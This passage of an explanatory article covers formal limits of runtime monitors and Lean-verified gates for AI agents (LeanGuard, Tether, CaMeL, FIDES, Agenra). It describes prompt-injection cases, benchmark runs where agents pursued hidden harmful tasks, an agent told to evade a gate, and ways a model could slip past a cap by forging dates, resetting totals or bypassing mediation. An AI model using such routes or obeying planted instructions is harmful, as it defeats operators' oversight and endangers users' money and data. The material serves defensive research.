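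Programs can cause this problem too. A script that only writes files performs ordinary actions, but what it writes may be harmful, such as a second script that deletes the bookings when a colleague runs it. If the colleague's computer has its own gate in front of the database, that gate can stop the deletion. But the airline has no such gate to stop a passenger from going home after reading a false cancellation notice.

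### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide policies on traces according to when a violation becomes certain. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), use two standard definitions, which cover endless traces as well as finite ones:

- A policy is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite beginning that already violates it, and no continuation of that beginning satisfies it.
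- A policy is a liveness property if every finite trace has at least one continuation that satisfies it.

"Never delete the bookings table" is a safety property, because it is violated as soon as the table is deleted. "Answer every complaint eventually" is a liveness property, because an answer could still come no matter how long a passenger has waited.

Many everyday rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. "Pay every approved refund exactly once" combines the safety property that the assistant never pays a refund twice with the liveness property that it eventually pays each one. Every policy that allows or forbids each trace independently of the others can be split this way. Only the policy that allows every trace is both a safety property and a liveness property. "Safety" in this sense has little to do with how much harm a violation does. For example, never sending a hotel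 voucher to a stranded passenger harms the passenger, but it is a liveness failure.

### Monitors that can only stop a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce safety properties and nothing else. Such a monitor sees only the run so far, so it cannot allow a forbidden beginning on the chance that later steps will correct it, because the program might end there. If it rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps. Together, these two conditions define a safety property.

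A third restriction is that the monitor checks each run separately, which rules out exact enforcement of policies on information flow. Whether a reply reveals something about another passenger can depend on whether the reply would have been different if that passenger's data had been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, and the monitor observes only one. Operators can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. This keeps the file's contents from leaving in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

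Monitors of this kind are easy to combine. If the airline runs one gate for its transfer cap and another for its ban on deletions, and an action must pass both, the two gates together enforce both policies. Different people can therefore write and test the rules separately.

A monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. The ban on delivering false sentences of arithmetic is a safety property, since the violation is complete when the message leaves, but no algorithm can decide for every sentence whether it is false. Hamlen and colleagues showed in 2006 that Schneider's class of policies is only an upper bound, because it includes some that no monitor can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues give the exact boundary for stop-only monitors under a strict definition of enforcement, which requires the monitor to leave acceptable runs unchanged. The policy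 must be a safety property, an algorithm must be able to judge every finite trace, and the policy must permit the program to do nothing, since otherwise even stopping the program before it acts would violate the policy.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti and colleagues study edit automata, monitors that can stop a program, suppress its actions, or insert actions of their own. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete and acceptable. Databases use the same idea in transactions. When a passenger changes flights, the system has to release one seat and book another. An edit automaton can hold the release until the booking arrives and then perform both, so that a program crash between the two steps doesn't leave the passenger without a seat.

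This power extends enforcement beyond safety properties to what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. An endless stream of completed seat changes meets this condition, because the trace is acceptable again after each one. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

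Monitors still cannot enforce other liveness properties, such as the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program can obey this rule while always opening the next file before closing the previous one. After it opens the first file, there is never a moment when all its files are closed, so a monitor that waited for such a moment would hold back the program's actions forever.

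The method also requires actions that the monitor can convincingly fake. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a counterexample. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, let the program wait for the reply, and then decide to block the message, because the reply depends on someone outside the system receiving it.

### Agents whose actions cannot be undone

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) drops the assumption that a monitor can hold actions back and release them later, because agents typically take actions such as sending emails and making payments. Ray's gate receives a proposed tool call and the history of actions that have taken effect, then allows the call, blocks it or substitutes another. Whatever it allows is final. A blocked call has no outside effect, and the agent may continue with something else.

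Ray illustrates the theory with an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- It never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- It never transfers more than a fixed total to any one recipient in a day.
- It sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

To enforce the revocation policy, the gate has to remember only whether the user has revoked access. For the transfer cap, it has to keep a running total for each recipient and day. A few lines of code can compute either verdict from the history and the proposed call. Checking the recipient under the personal-data policy is equally simple, because a program can look them up in the list. But deciding whether an email contains personal data requires a judgment about meaning. A program can search the email for passport numbers, but it may miss "the lady in 14C needs somewhere to keep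 her insulin". In practice the gate has to rely on a learned judge, which can be wrong.

Ray's theorem separates these cases by treating any outside judgment as an oracle, a source of yes-or-no answers assumed to be correct. Given those answers, a gate can exactly enforce a policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can recognize the traces that have not yet violated it. (The theorem excludes policies that no endless trace could satisfy.) Ray also proves a more specific version for gates with a finite set of states, a few stored values and a counter for each recipient or other key, which is roughly what the rule languages for agents provide. All three policies meet the condition given a perfect detector of personal data. With a real detector, the gate still guarantees the cap and the revocation policy, but how well it enforces the personal data policy depends on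 the detector's error rates.

The guarantee covers every possible series of proposals. A hidden instruction in a passenger's email may change which transfers the model proposes, but the cap still applies to all of them. Ray also shows that the gate cannot enforce any more policies by substituting actions or making random choices.

### Why no gate can ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed

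The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" fails Ray's condition because it is not a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow or refuse it. If the gate refuses, it interferes with any agent that would have obtained the confirmation a minute later and obeyed the rule. If the gate allows the payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule, but at no particular moment, and the gate cannot reverse the payment.

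The general proof has the same structure. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite trace violates it even though every finite beginning of that trace could still continue into an acceptable one. At each step, the gate has the same information as it would in an acceptable trace, where it must not interfere. It therefore allows every action in the violating trace.

An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived. That works if an accountant at the airline confirms, but not if the confirmation is a receipt from the recipient, who can't send it before being paid. If the accountant confirms, the airline can instead require confirmation before payment, which is a safety property that an ordinary gate can enforce.

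The airline could also forbid the agent from doing anything after a payment except obtaining its confirmation. Schneider discusses a similar rule for a seller who has taken a customer's money and may then do nothing but provide the service. The monitor can enforce this rule, but the seller may still stop without providing the service. A deadline does not solve the problem either. "Confirmed within an hour" is a safety property, because the violation is complete after an hour. But a monitor prevents violations by stopping the next event, and it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider notes that a monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, because it can stop those steps.

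### A daily cap in numbers

Suppose the cap is 500 per recipient per day, and the agent proposes three transfers to the same recipient on one day. Before each transfer, the gate adds the proposed amount to the total so far and compares the sum with 500.

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | allow |
| 250 | 200 | 450 | allow |
| 100 | 450 | 550 | block |

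The blocked transfer does not count, so the total stays at 450 and the gate would still allow a transfer of 50. Each amount is far below 500, so a check on individual transfers would have passed all three. The gate must also reject negative amounts, as Ray's version of the rule does. Otherwise a transfer of −300 would lower the total and allow more transfers.

The gate guarantees that no recipient's total for the day exceeds 500, but little else. It does not guarantee that the recipient is the right person, that the airline owed the money, or that the refund reason was true. If the model copies the account number from another passenger's booking, 450 goes to a stranger without breaking the rule. One person with two accounts can receive 1,000, and a hundred recipients can receive 50,000 in total. An agent can also pay the same person 500 just before midnight and 500 just after.

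More rules can close some of these gaps. A cap on the total for all recipients would limit the loss to a known amount. The gate could compare each payee with the account that paid for the booking, if the airline keeps a record that the model cannot alter. But a rule cannot check whether the passenger deserved the refund if that depends on a conversation at the check-in desk that nobody recorded.

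### Checking the rules themselves

An airline with hundreds of rules would like a program to find mistakes in them. A basic test is whether a rule can ever block anything. A rule that applies only to transfers both above 500 and below 50 never will, probably because someone mistyped a number. Ray shows that whether a program can always carry out this test depends on the language used to write the rules.

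The test is decidable for a language with three kinds of rule. The first kind stores values and compares them for equality, as in "only the person who logged in may open the file". The second keeps separate counters for each key, such as a recipient, and the third keeps a fixed number of counters for the whole system. Counters can only increase, and a rule can compare a counter only with a fixed number. Ray's transfer cap and revocation policy both fit this language, as do the common access rules in Progent, a rule language for agents.

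Two simplifications make the analysis finite. For a cap of 500, all totals above 500 have the same effect, so the program needs to distinguish only 502 cases: the whole numbers from 0 to 500, and "more than 500". It also needs to consider only one recipient, because each recipient has a separate counter and the same rule applies to all. Each day gets a new counter, so the daily reset never requires decreasing one. The program can then search the remaining combinations for one that breaks the rule. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the rules, although the search may take a very long time.

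The test becomes undecidable if the language allows two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A short program using two such counters can carry out any computation. For any such program, Ray constructs a rule that the agent can break only if the program halts, so an algorithm that could always tell whether a rule can be broken would solve the halting problem. The test is also undecidable with counters that only go up if a rule can compare them with each other, because one counter can record all the increases and another all the decreases, and the two are equal exactly when the value they represent is zero.

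If the airline wanted returned transfers to free up part of the cap, its counters would have to go down as well as up. The rule would then fall outside the language that Ray proved analyzable, though that alone would not make it impossible to analyze. A gate could still enforce the rule easily, because it only needs to update the counters after each action, even when no general program can predict whether the rule will ever block one.

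This kind of analysis would not detect a cap mistyped as 5,000 instead of 500, because a cap of 5,000 can still block transfers and so passes the test.

### What the theorems assume

The theorems all describe a gate that receives every relevant action, has correct information and applies the right rule. The first condition is older than the theorems. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and feared that a malicious user would write a program to take control of it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on how to build a system that could withstand such an attack. The study led to the idea of the reference monitor, which *Science of Security Historical Perspective* sums up in three requirements: the monitor gets control at every event that matters to the policy, it blocks any event that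 would violate the policy, and nobody can tamper with it.

Complete mediation requires every relevant action to pass through the gate. If the refund assistant can pay only through the payment tool, a gate on that tool is enough. If it can also run shell commands on a machine that stores the bank password, it can make a payment that the gate never receives. Schneider gives the same warning about the ban on messages after a file read, which works only if the definition of "send" includes every way to send, such as requesting a web page whose address contains the data. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks computing power from one that cannot observe the relevant events. A better algorithm may help in the first case, but no algorithm can block a payment that bypasses the gate.

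Testing cannot fully establish complete mediation. Anderson describes "tiger teams" that tried to break into computer systems, and every known team had succeeded. Anderson argues that if a team had failed, nobody would have known whether the system was secure. The study concluded that designers had to build security in from the start, because there was little chance of adding it later.

The gate's information must be correct too. Ray's daily cap relies on a trusted clock to date each transfer. If the model filled in the date as part of the tool call, it could write tomorrow's date and start a new allowance. The running total must be stored where the agent cannot write, or a single command could reset it to zero. The theorems also assume that actions arrive one after another. Suppose a recipient has already received 200, and two copies of the assistant propose transfers of 250 and 100 at once.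 If the gate checks both against the old total, it gets 450 and 300 and allows both, and the recipient ends up with 550. The software has to make one transfer wait until the gate has counted the other.

Finally, the theorems take the rule as given, so the specification gap remains. Revocation is simple to enforce when the user presses a button, but a user might instead write "please stop contacting people for me", which someone or something must interpret before the gate can act on it. Schneider recommends comparing what a formal rule implies in particular situations with what its writers intended. For the cap, one such situation is the pair of payments on either side of midnight. The airline could accept this or prevent it by counting over any 24 hours instead of by date.

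## Proofs about policy monitors that have been built

The theorems of Schneider, Ligatti and Ray describe ideal gates, and a programmer can still make mistakes when turning one into code. Several research groups have therefore built gates with machine-checked proofs. They used Lean, a programming language in which programmers can also state theorems about their programs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proofs. Such a proof shows that the code matches a mathematical description of what it should compute, but not that the gate has the right rule or receives correct information.

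### How LeanGuard decides on a tool call

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy in Lean. In the paper's example, a customer of an online shop wants to exchange an item. A tool returns text with a planted instruction to charge the price difference to a stranger's gift card and a claim that the customer has already approved. The agent follows the instruction and proposes the exchange as an ordinary tool call.

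LeanGuard intercepts the call before it reaches the shop's system. A program called the adapter takes a snapshot of the shop's database and derives the facts the policy needs, such as who owns the order and which payment methods are on the account. LeanGuard relies only on these facts and its own journal of earlier events, not on text in a tool's output, so the planted claim of approval has no effect.

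The policy contains three kinds of rule. A permit places an action in a class that the agent may perform, and without one LeanGuard denies the call. A requirement adds a condition, for instance that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. A forbid blocks an action even if a permit covers it. The decision combines them:

allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produces an error)

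LeanGuard blocks the exchange because the customer has not confirmed it and the gift card is not on the account. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a separate screen, and LeanGuard allows the new call.

Rules can also refer to the past. An airline could require that the agent has already looked up a booking, or that a condition has held since a certain event. LeanGuard records an admitted call in its journal before the tool runs, so an agent cannot repeat a refund while the outcome of the first attempt is unknown.

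The last condition in the formula makes the gate fail closed. Suppose a rule allows refunds for tickets that are not marked "non-refundable", and the database has no fare type for one ticket. A carelessly written program might treat "this ticket is non-refundable" as false, and the "not" in the rule would then make the program allow the refund. LeanGuard treats the missing fare type as an error, not as a false statement, and denies the refund.

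### What the soundness theorem covers

The theorem is that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call, the evidence and the history satisfy the policy as defined in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Sankar and colleagues write this definition separately from the code that evaluates the rules, and prove that the two agree for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so checking them doesn't delay live calls.

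The theorem implies that the agent cannot cause a change the policy denies if the adapter's facts match the real state of the system and every consequential tool call passes through the gate (complete mediation again). Nobody has proved either condition. The theorem would still be true if the adapter reported the wrong owner for every order.

The theorem also takes the formal policy as given. For the experiments, a language model drafted Lean rules from written instructions for customer-service agents, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The resulting 45 rules, which take up 583 lines, cover only the instructions that a gate on tool calls can enforce. For customer consent, the theorem guarantees only that an unused confirmation of the exact action is on record, not that the program that created the record interpreted the customer correctly. In the experiments, a separate model call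 stood in for the confirmation screen.

### Forbidden calls and flagged conversations

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. Without LeanGuard, the agents executed at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. The replay could not check consent, so the true number may be higher. With LeanGuard, the agents executed none. This result follows from the design, since LeanGuard executes only calls that it allows, and the experiment confirms that the software worked this way.

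The gate lowered the task success rate from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent received only a notice that the denied call had not run. When the agent also received the violated rule and a hint, the rate was 70.9%, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

The experiment had a second measure of compliance. A learned judge, the largest of the five models, read the conversations and flagged those in which an executed call broke the original written instructions. It flagged 9.7% without the gate and 5.6% with it, or 6.5% when denials included feedback. LeanGuard had admitted every call in the conversations that the judge still flagged. So either the Lean rules omit part of the written instructions, which is the specification gap, or the judge was wrong, or LeanGuard had false evidence. Sankar and colleagues sort the 182 flagged calls from both versions of the gate by the reason for the objection,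 which allows a rough estimate:

| The judge's objection | Calls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, although LeanGuard had a confirmation on record | 71 | Judge error or a false record |
| Breach of a rule that depends on facts the judge did not have | 37 | Judge error |
| Transfers to a human, missing consent where no Lean rule requires it, and other unformalized matters | 46 | Specification gap |
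| Order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 23 | Judge error, since the instructions do not regulate this |
| Calls that only read data | 5 | Unclear |

By this count, the specification gap explains at most about a quarter of the flagged calls, and clear judge errors explain about a third. In one typical error, the judge objected to activating roaming even though the system had recorded that the customer was abroad. The 71 disputes over consent are harder to assign. An audit of the conversations with feedback found that some confirmation records were wrong, including one that left out the customer's limit on a payment. When a record is wrong, the theorem still holds, but its first condition is not met. The count also leaves out any breach of the written instructions that both the gate and the judge missed, so the real gap could be larger.

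Lean can sometimes correct a denied call. In a test on recorded denials, it searched for a small change to the call's arguments and proved that the policy would allow the changed call. This worked for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, and took a median of two milliseconds. Most of the corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The proof doesn't show that the customer would want the new call. That depends on a list of acceptable changes, which people have to write.

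### The cost of a read-only agent

Sankar and colleagues also used DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent harmful instructions directly or plants them in material that the agent reads. They let the agents read the customer's own records and public data, but not write anything. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones. The share of harmless tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

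Most of this loss comes from the read-only policy. The agents failed 1,918 harmless tasks with the gate that they completed without it. In 992 of these, the gate had blocked a patient registration in a simulated clinic, and in 810 it had blocked some other write. Excluding the medical tasks, completion fell from 60.2% without the gate to 24.3% with it. On telecom tasks, which rarely need writes, completion barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.3%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

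In travel, finance and law, no direct attack succeeded, but the agents also completed no harmless tasks. This is weak evidence for the gate, because a gate that blocked every action would produce the same results. A travel agent needs some write access to book flights, and the experiment did not measure how many attacks would succeed under a policy that grants it.

LeanGuard checks tool calls but does not inspect replies. It admitted no call that changed anything in the 289 attacks that succeeded despite it. The harm was in the reply, for example a misreported bill, a false statement of company policy or a manipulated diagnosis. For travel and customer-service attacks that the benchmark judged only by the text of the reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%.

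### Following data from file to file

LeanGuard can apply a rule only if it can determine beforehand what a tool will do. On DTap it stopped 2,728 shell commands because it could not determine their effects. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate from Google DeepMind and partner institutions for agents that work mainly through shell commands.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to open files, write to them or use the network. It translates these into eleven abstract actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them all, Tether makes the changes permanent; otherwise it discards the copy. A network request cannot be recalled once sent, so a local proxy holds each one while Tether checks the actions so far, then forwards or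 drops it.

The rules refer to information-flow labels, which travel with the data and record how confidential it is or how trustworthy its source is. Tether's main policy has four levels of confidentiality (public, internal, sensitive and secret) and two of trust. When a program combines data from several files, the result gets the most restrictive of their labels. The agent also has a label, so once it reads a sensitive file, Tether treats what it writes afterwards as potentially sensitive. Copying a file passes its label to the copy but doesn't change the agent's label, because the contents never enter the model's input.

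Suppose an agent may read a company's inventory, servers.csv, and may post status reports to an outside website, but must not send the inventory there. A single rule covers this by allowing an upload only if the file is labeled "public".

| Step | Command | Label of report.txt afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt | public | allow |
| 2 | Copy servers.csv over report.txt | sensitive | allow |
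| 3 | Upload report.txt | sensitive | deny |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a program that checked only the command text would have to treat them the same way. The rule still works if the agent copies the inventory through ten temporary files, because the label follows each copy. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with Dogwood, an Amazon gate that applies rules to a log of past events. Dogwood needs a separate pattern for each length of the chain of copies. A broader rule could block every upload of a file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block harmless reports.

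System calls do not show which bytes a program used, so if a script reads one file and later writes another, Tether treats data as having moved from the first to the second. This can block harmless work, but it keeps Tether from missing a real transfer among the actions it traces.

### The trusted computing base

Tether's theorems concern sequences of abstract actions. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy used in the experiments, all of which hold for sequences of any length. One is that secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without any. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot gain administrator rights. The policy has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions, so a person reading it could easily miss a harmful combination. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean's kernel checks every step, so this does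 not make them less reliable.

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold in practice. For Tether, it includes the operating system, the program that records system calls, the disposable file system, the network proxy, the translation into abstract actions, and Lean's own kernel, compiler and runtime. The translation is especially prone to error because Linux offers many ways to move data between files. If the translator misses one, the destination keeps its old label and the gate may allow a forbidden upload.

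No proof covers the translator, so Sistla and colleagues tested it. They generated random chains of file operations and compared Tether's verdicts with the correct ones. They also told an agent to get around the gate on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether, as the team found and repaired gaps in the tracing that the theorems about abstract actions could not have revealed.

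Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules, has a production rule engine written in Rust and a separate model of the engine written in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes proofs of the model's important properties and automated tests that send random inputs to both versions and compare the answers. The proofs apply only to the model, so the evidence that the production engine behaves the same way comes from testing. LeanGuard and Tether avoid this split by running the Lean code itself, but they depend on Lean's compiler. *How We Built Cedar* warns that a bug in that compiler could create a security problem, and that Lean has few developers and lacks many common libraries.

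Another way to strengthen the base is to let the operating system enforce the rule. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel with its own machine-checked proofs. The kernel gives each program capabilities, or rights to use particular functions. The experiment used part of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions try to divert an agent from its user's task. The two seL4 configurations gave the model the same list of functions but different capabilities, so the drop between them came from the kernel's enforcement and not from a change in the prompt. The benchmark's tools still ran on an ordinary computer outside seL4, where the kernel's proofs do not apply.

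### Attacks that break no system-level rule

Sistla and colleagues evaluated Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent did only its assigned work, and in others it also pursued a hidden harmful task. Among the runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, it blocked all 344 harmful ones and wrongly blocked 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to. In another 17, the agent ran commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if the agent has no use for them.

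On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a Claude model judges proposed commands, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy added to its instructions, it caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones.

Tether's perfect score depends on how Sistla and colleagues chose the policy and the runs. They refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so its error rates on new tasks may be higher. They also left out runs in which the agent started background processes or used a database. Tether can detect these and block them or ask the user, but it cannot yet follow the data inside them.

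A better tracer would not help with the remaining exclusions. The paper reports that 28.2% of the runs from MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those from LinuxArena require interpreting the content. For example, an agent with permission to edit a program can add a malicious change to it without copying a secret or contacting a forbidden website. Its system calls can look exactly like those of an honest repair.

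Forbidding all edits to the program would prevent the agent from doing its job. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a learned classifier that interprets the content and passes its output to the gate. The guarantee would then hold only when the classifier is right, just as Ray's theorem depends on a perfect detector of personal data.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents planted instructions from changing which actions an agent takes. CaMeL divides the work between two models (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Suppose an airline employee asks an assistant to find a passenger's new address in an email and send the itinerary there.

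1. A privileged model receives the employee's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: fetch the email, extract the address, send the itinerary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter passes the email to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value in a set format.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the airline's policy to the call and its arguments.

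Even if the email contains an instruction to cancel other bookings, the program has no step for cancelling them, and the model that wrote the program never receives the email. CaMeL fixes the possible steps using only trusted input, so this protection does not depend on either model resisting manipulation.

Planted text can still change the data. The email could lead the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, and the correct program would then send the itinerary to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. The airline's policy could require that itineraries go only to addresses from the bookings database. That rule would block the attack but also the employee's legitimate request, because the new address exists only in the email.

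Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps run. If the program waives a fee whenever an email mentions a medical emergency, anyone who writes such an email can trigger the waiver. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents, calls this branch steering. The extended system guarantees that untrusted data cannot add a new path to the combined plan, though the data may select among the existing ones. Branch steering is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because their plans need branches for many things that might appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tests redundant checks as a mitigation, but describes the vulnerability as inherent in systems whose steps depend on data.

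Planning ahead is also difficult when the task is in the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools. The paper's system, Microsoft's FIDES, lets the model choose one step at a time while ordinary code tracks labels for confidentiality and trust. Once untrusted text enters the conversation, the policy can block consequential actions such as sending email to an outside address.

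A single untrusted document could therefore prevent the agent from finishing its work. FIDES reduces this problem by storing the document in a variable and giving the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about them, with constrained decoding to restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no cannot contain a planted instruction, so the policy can treat it less strictly than free text, although the answer may still be wrong.

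With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, some attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so labels alone were not enough. Without policy checks, FIDES also had 6.3% lower utility than a basic agent, because hiding and revealing data added complexity. With the checks on, hiding data let FIDES complete more tasks than the basic agent, on average 8% more when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used the reasoning model o1.

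CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, extends CaMeL by checking the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python without open-ended loops, so Rice's theorem does not rule out this check. CaMeLoT can therefore translate each program into a finite model and examine every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the checker returns that path to the privileged model, which tries to write a better program.

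CaMeLoT has the complete plan, so it can check rules that a gate on individual actions cannot enforce, such as "every open incident ticket is eventually closed". If the plan passes, every path through it contains the required step, but the tool that closes the ticket may still fail when the plan runs. The translation treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

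### Proofs about changing a policy

A harmless-looking edit to a policy can change what an agent may do. *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation of Cedar policies into logic that is precise enough to compare an old set of rules with a new one. After a team reorganizes its policies, a program can use it to check whether they still authorize exactly the same requests.

Cedar judges each request separately, so this comparison is enough. It is not enough when permissions can be used up, as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show with a small example in *Agenra*. An agent may delete file A once and file B once. Its first permission covers one deletion of B, its second covers one deletion of A, and the gate always uses the first permission in the list that fits. The operator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission and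 can no longer delete B. It can, however, delete A a second time, which the original permissions did not allow.

A better rule for choosing which permission to use would not always help. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of either A or B, and another allows a single deletion of either A or C. When the agent asks to delete A, the gate has to use up one of them. Using the first rules out deleting B later, and using the second rules out deleting C. The permissions are enough for either sequence, but the gate has to choose before the second request arrives.

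Agenra certifies a revision by relating the usage counters under the old policy to those under the new one. Whenever the old policy can count an action against a permission, the new policy must be able to do so too, and the updated counters must again be related. If this holds at the start and after every step, the new policy allows every sequence of actions that the old one allowed, however long. Lean checks the argument. Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 revisions they wrote, 21 of which preserved all the old workflows. Agenra certified those 21 and no others. The researchers note that their own examples do not show how often it could certify the changes developers actually make.

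They also certified a real change to the app builder Dyad that raised a message limit from five to ten. But Dyad restores part of the limit when a message fails and resets it after a certain period, and Agenra's model includes neither behavior. The certificate therefore applies only to successful messages within one period.

A policy change can preserve every old workflow and still allow actions that the policy should forbid, so an operator has to check for those separately. In another test application, the agent may send a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two preserves every old workflow, so Agenra certifies the change, but the agent can then send the report twice. The proofs also assume that the gate handles one call at a time, and they rely on unverified Python code to translate the policy and to run exactly the call that Lean has checked.

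The first policy for the report application also had a specification gap. It let the agent send only public text, and only to Alice's address, but did not require the text to be the report. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed calls from their trials with language models, the policy allowed five calls that a hand-written guard rejected. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields from the report. An agent could still satisfy that rule by running the tool on an unrelated document and sending the result, so they needed another rule to restrict the tool's input.

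## Checking content against records, formal rules and proofs

The rules for Shivakumar and colleagues' report application control which tool a text comes from, but they don't check whether the text is right. A program can check content when it has something exact to compare it with, such as a database of court cases, a policy written in logic or the rules of mathematical proof. A person or model still has to match ordinary wording to these records or rules, and errors often occur at this step.

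### Looking up cases, quotations and amounts

In 2023 two lawyers submitted a brief to a federal court in Manhattan that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them both, writing in *Mata v. Avianca* that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Most involve people who represented themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK.

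These counts include only the mistakes that someone noticed, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no mistakes, so the counts are not error rates. Charlotin's database also includes hallucinated content other than invented cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

A lookup can catch an invented court case. The program extracts the citation, which usually gives a case name, a volume and a page, and searches for it in a database of court records. It should compare the name as well as the numbers, because an invented name can come with a real volume and page. If the search finds nothing, the case may be fake or the database may be incomplete, so a person has to look further.

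A successful search shows that the case exists, but the case may not support the argument. A federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance dispute and ordered the attorney to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The attorney had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" case citations and holdings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A holding is the point of law that a court decided. If a brief attributes an invented holding to a real case, the citation still passes the lookup.

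A program can easily check whether a quotation appears word for word in its source, but a match doesn't show that the quotation preserves the source's meaning. If a judgment contains the sentence "We cannot accept that the airline is liable", and a brief quotes the court as writing "the airline is liable", the quotation passes because those words appear in the judgment. The check can also reject an accurate quotation because of a curly apostrophe or a line break. Programmers can make the check ignore such differences, but if it ignores all punctuation, it will also miss a moved comma that changes the meaning.

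A program that checks an amount has to compare it with the right record. If it tests only whether 212.40 appears somewhere in the airline's bookings database, another passenger's fare can pass the test. It should fetch the fare for this passenger's booking, using the booking number from the passenger's login, since the model could write the wrong number in its reply. Even then, a matching fare does not show that the airline owes a refund, which depends on the refund policy.

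### Testing an answer against a policy

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, sells a service for such questions called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model translates a policy document into variables, such as "the passenger traveled", and logical rules that connect them. People can then test and correct the result.
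2. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion.
3. A solver compares the translations with one another and tests the conclusion against the rules.

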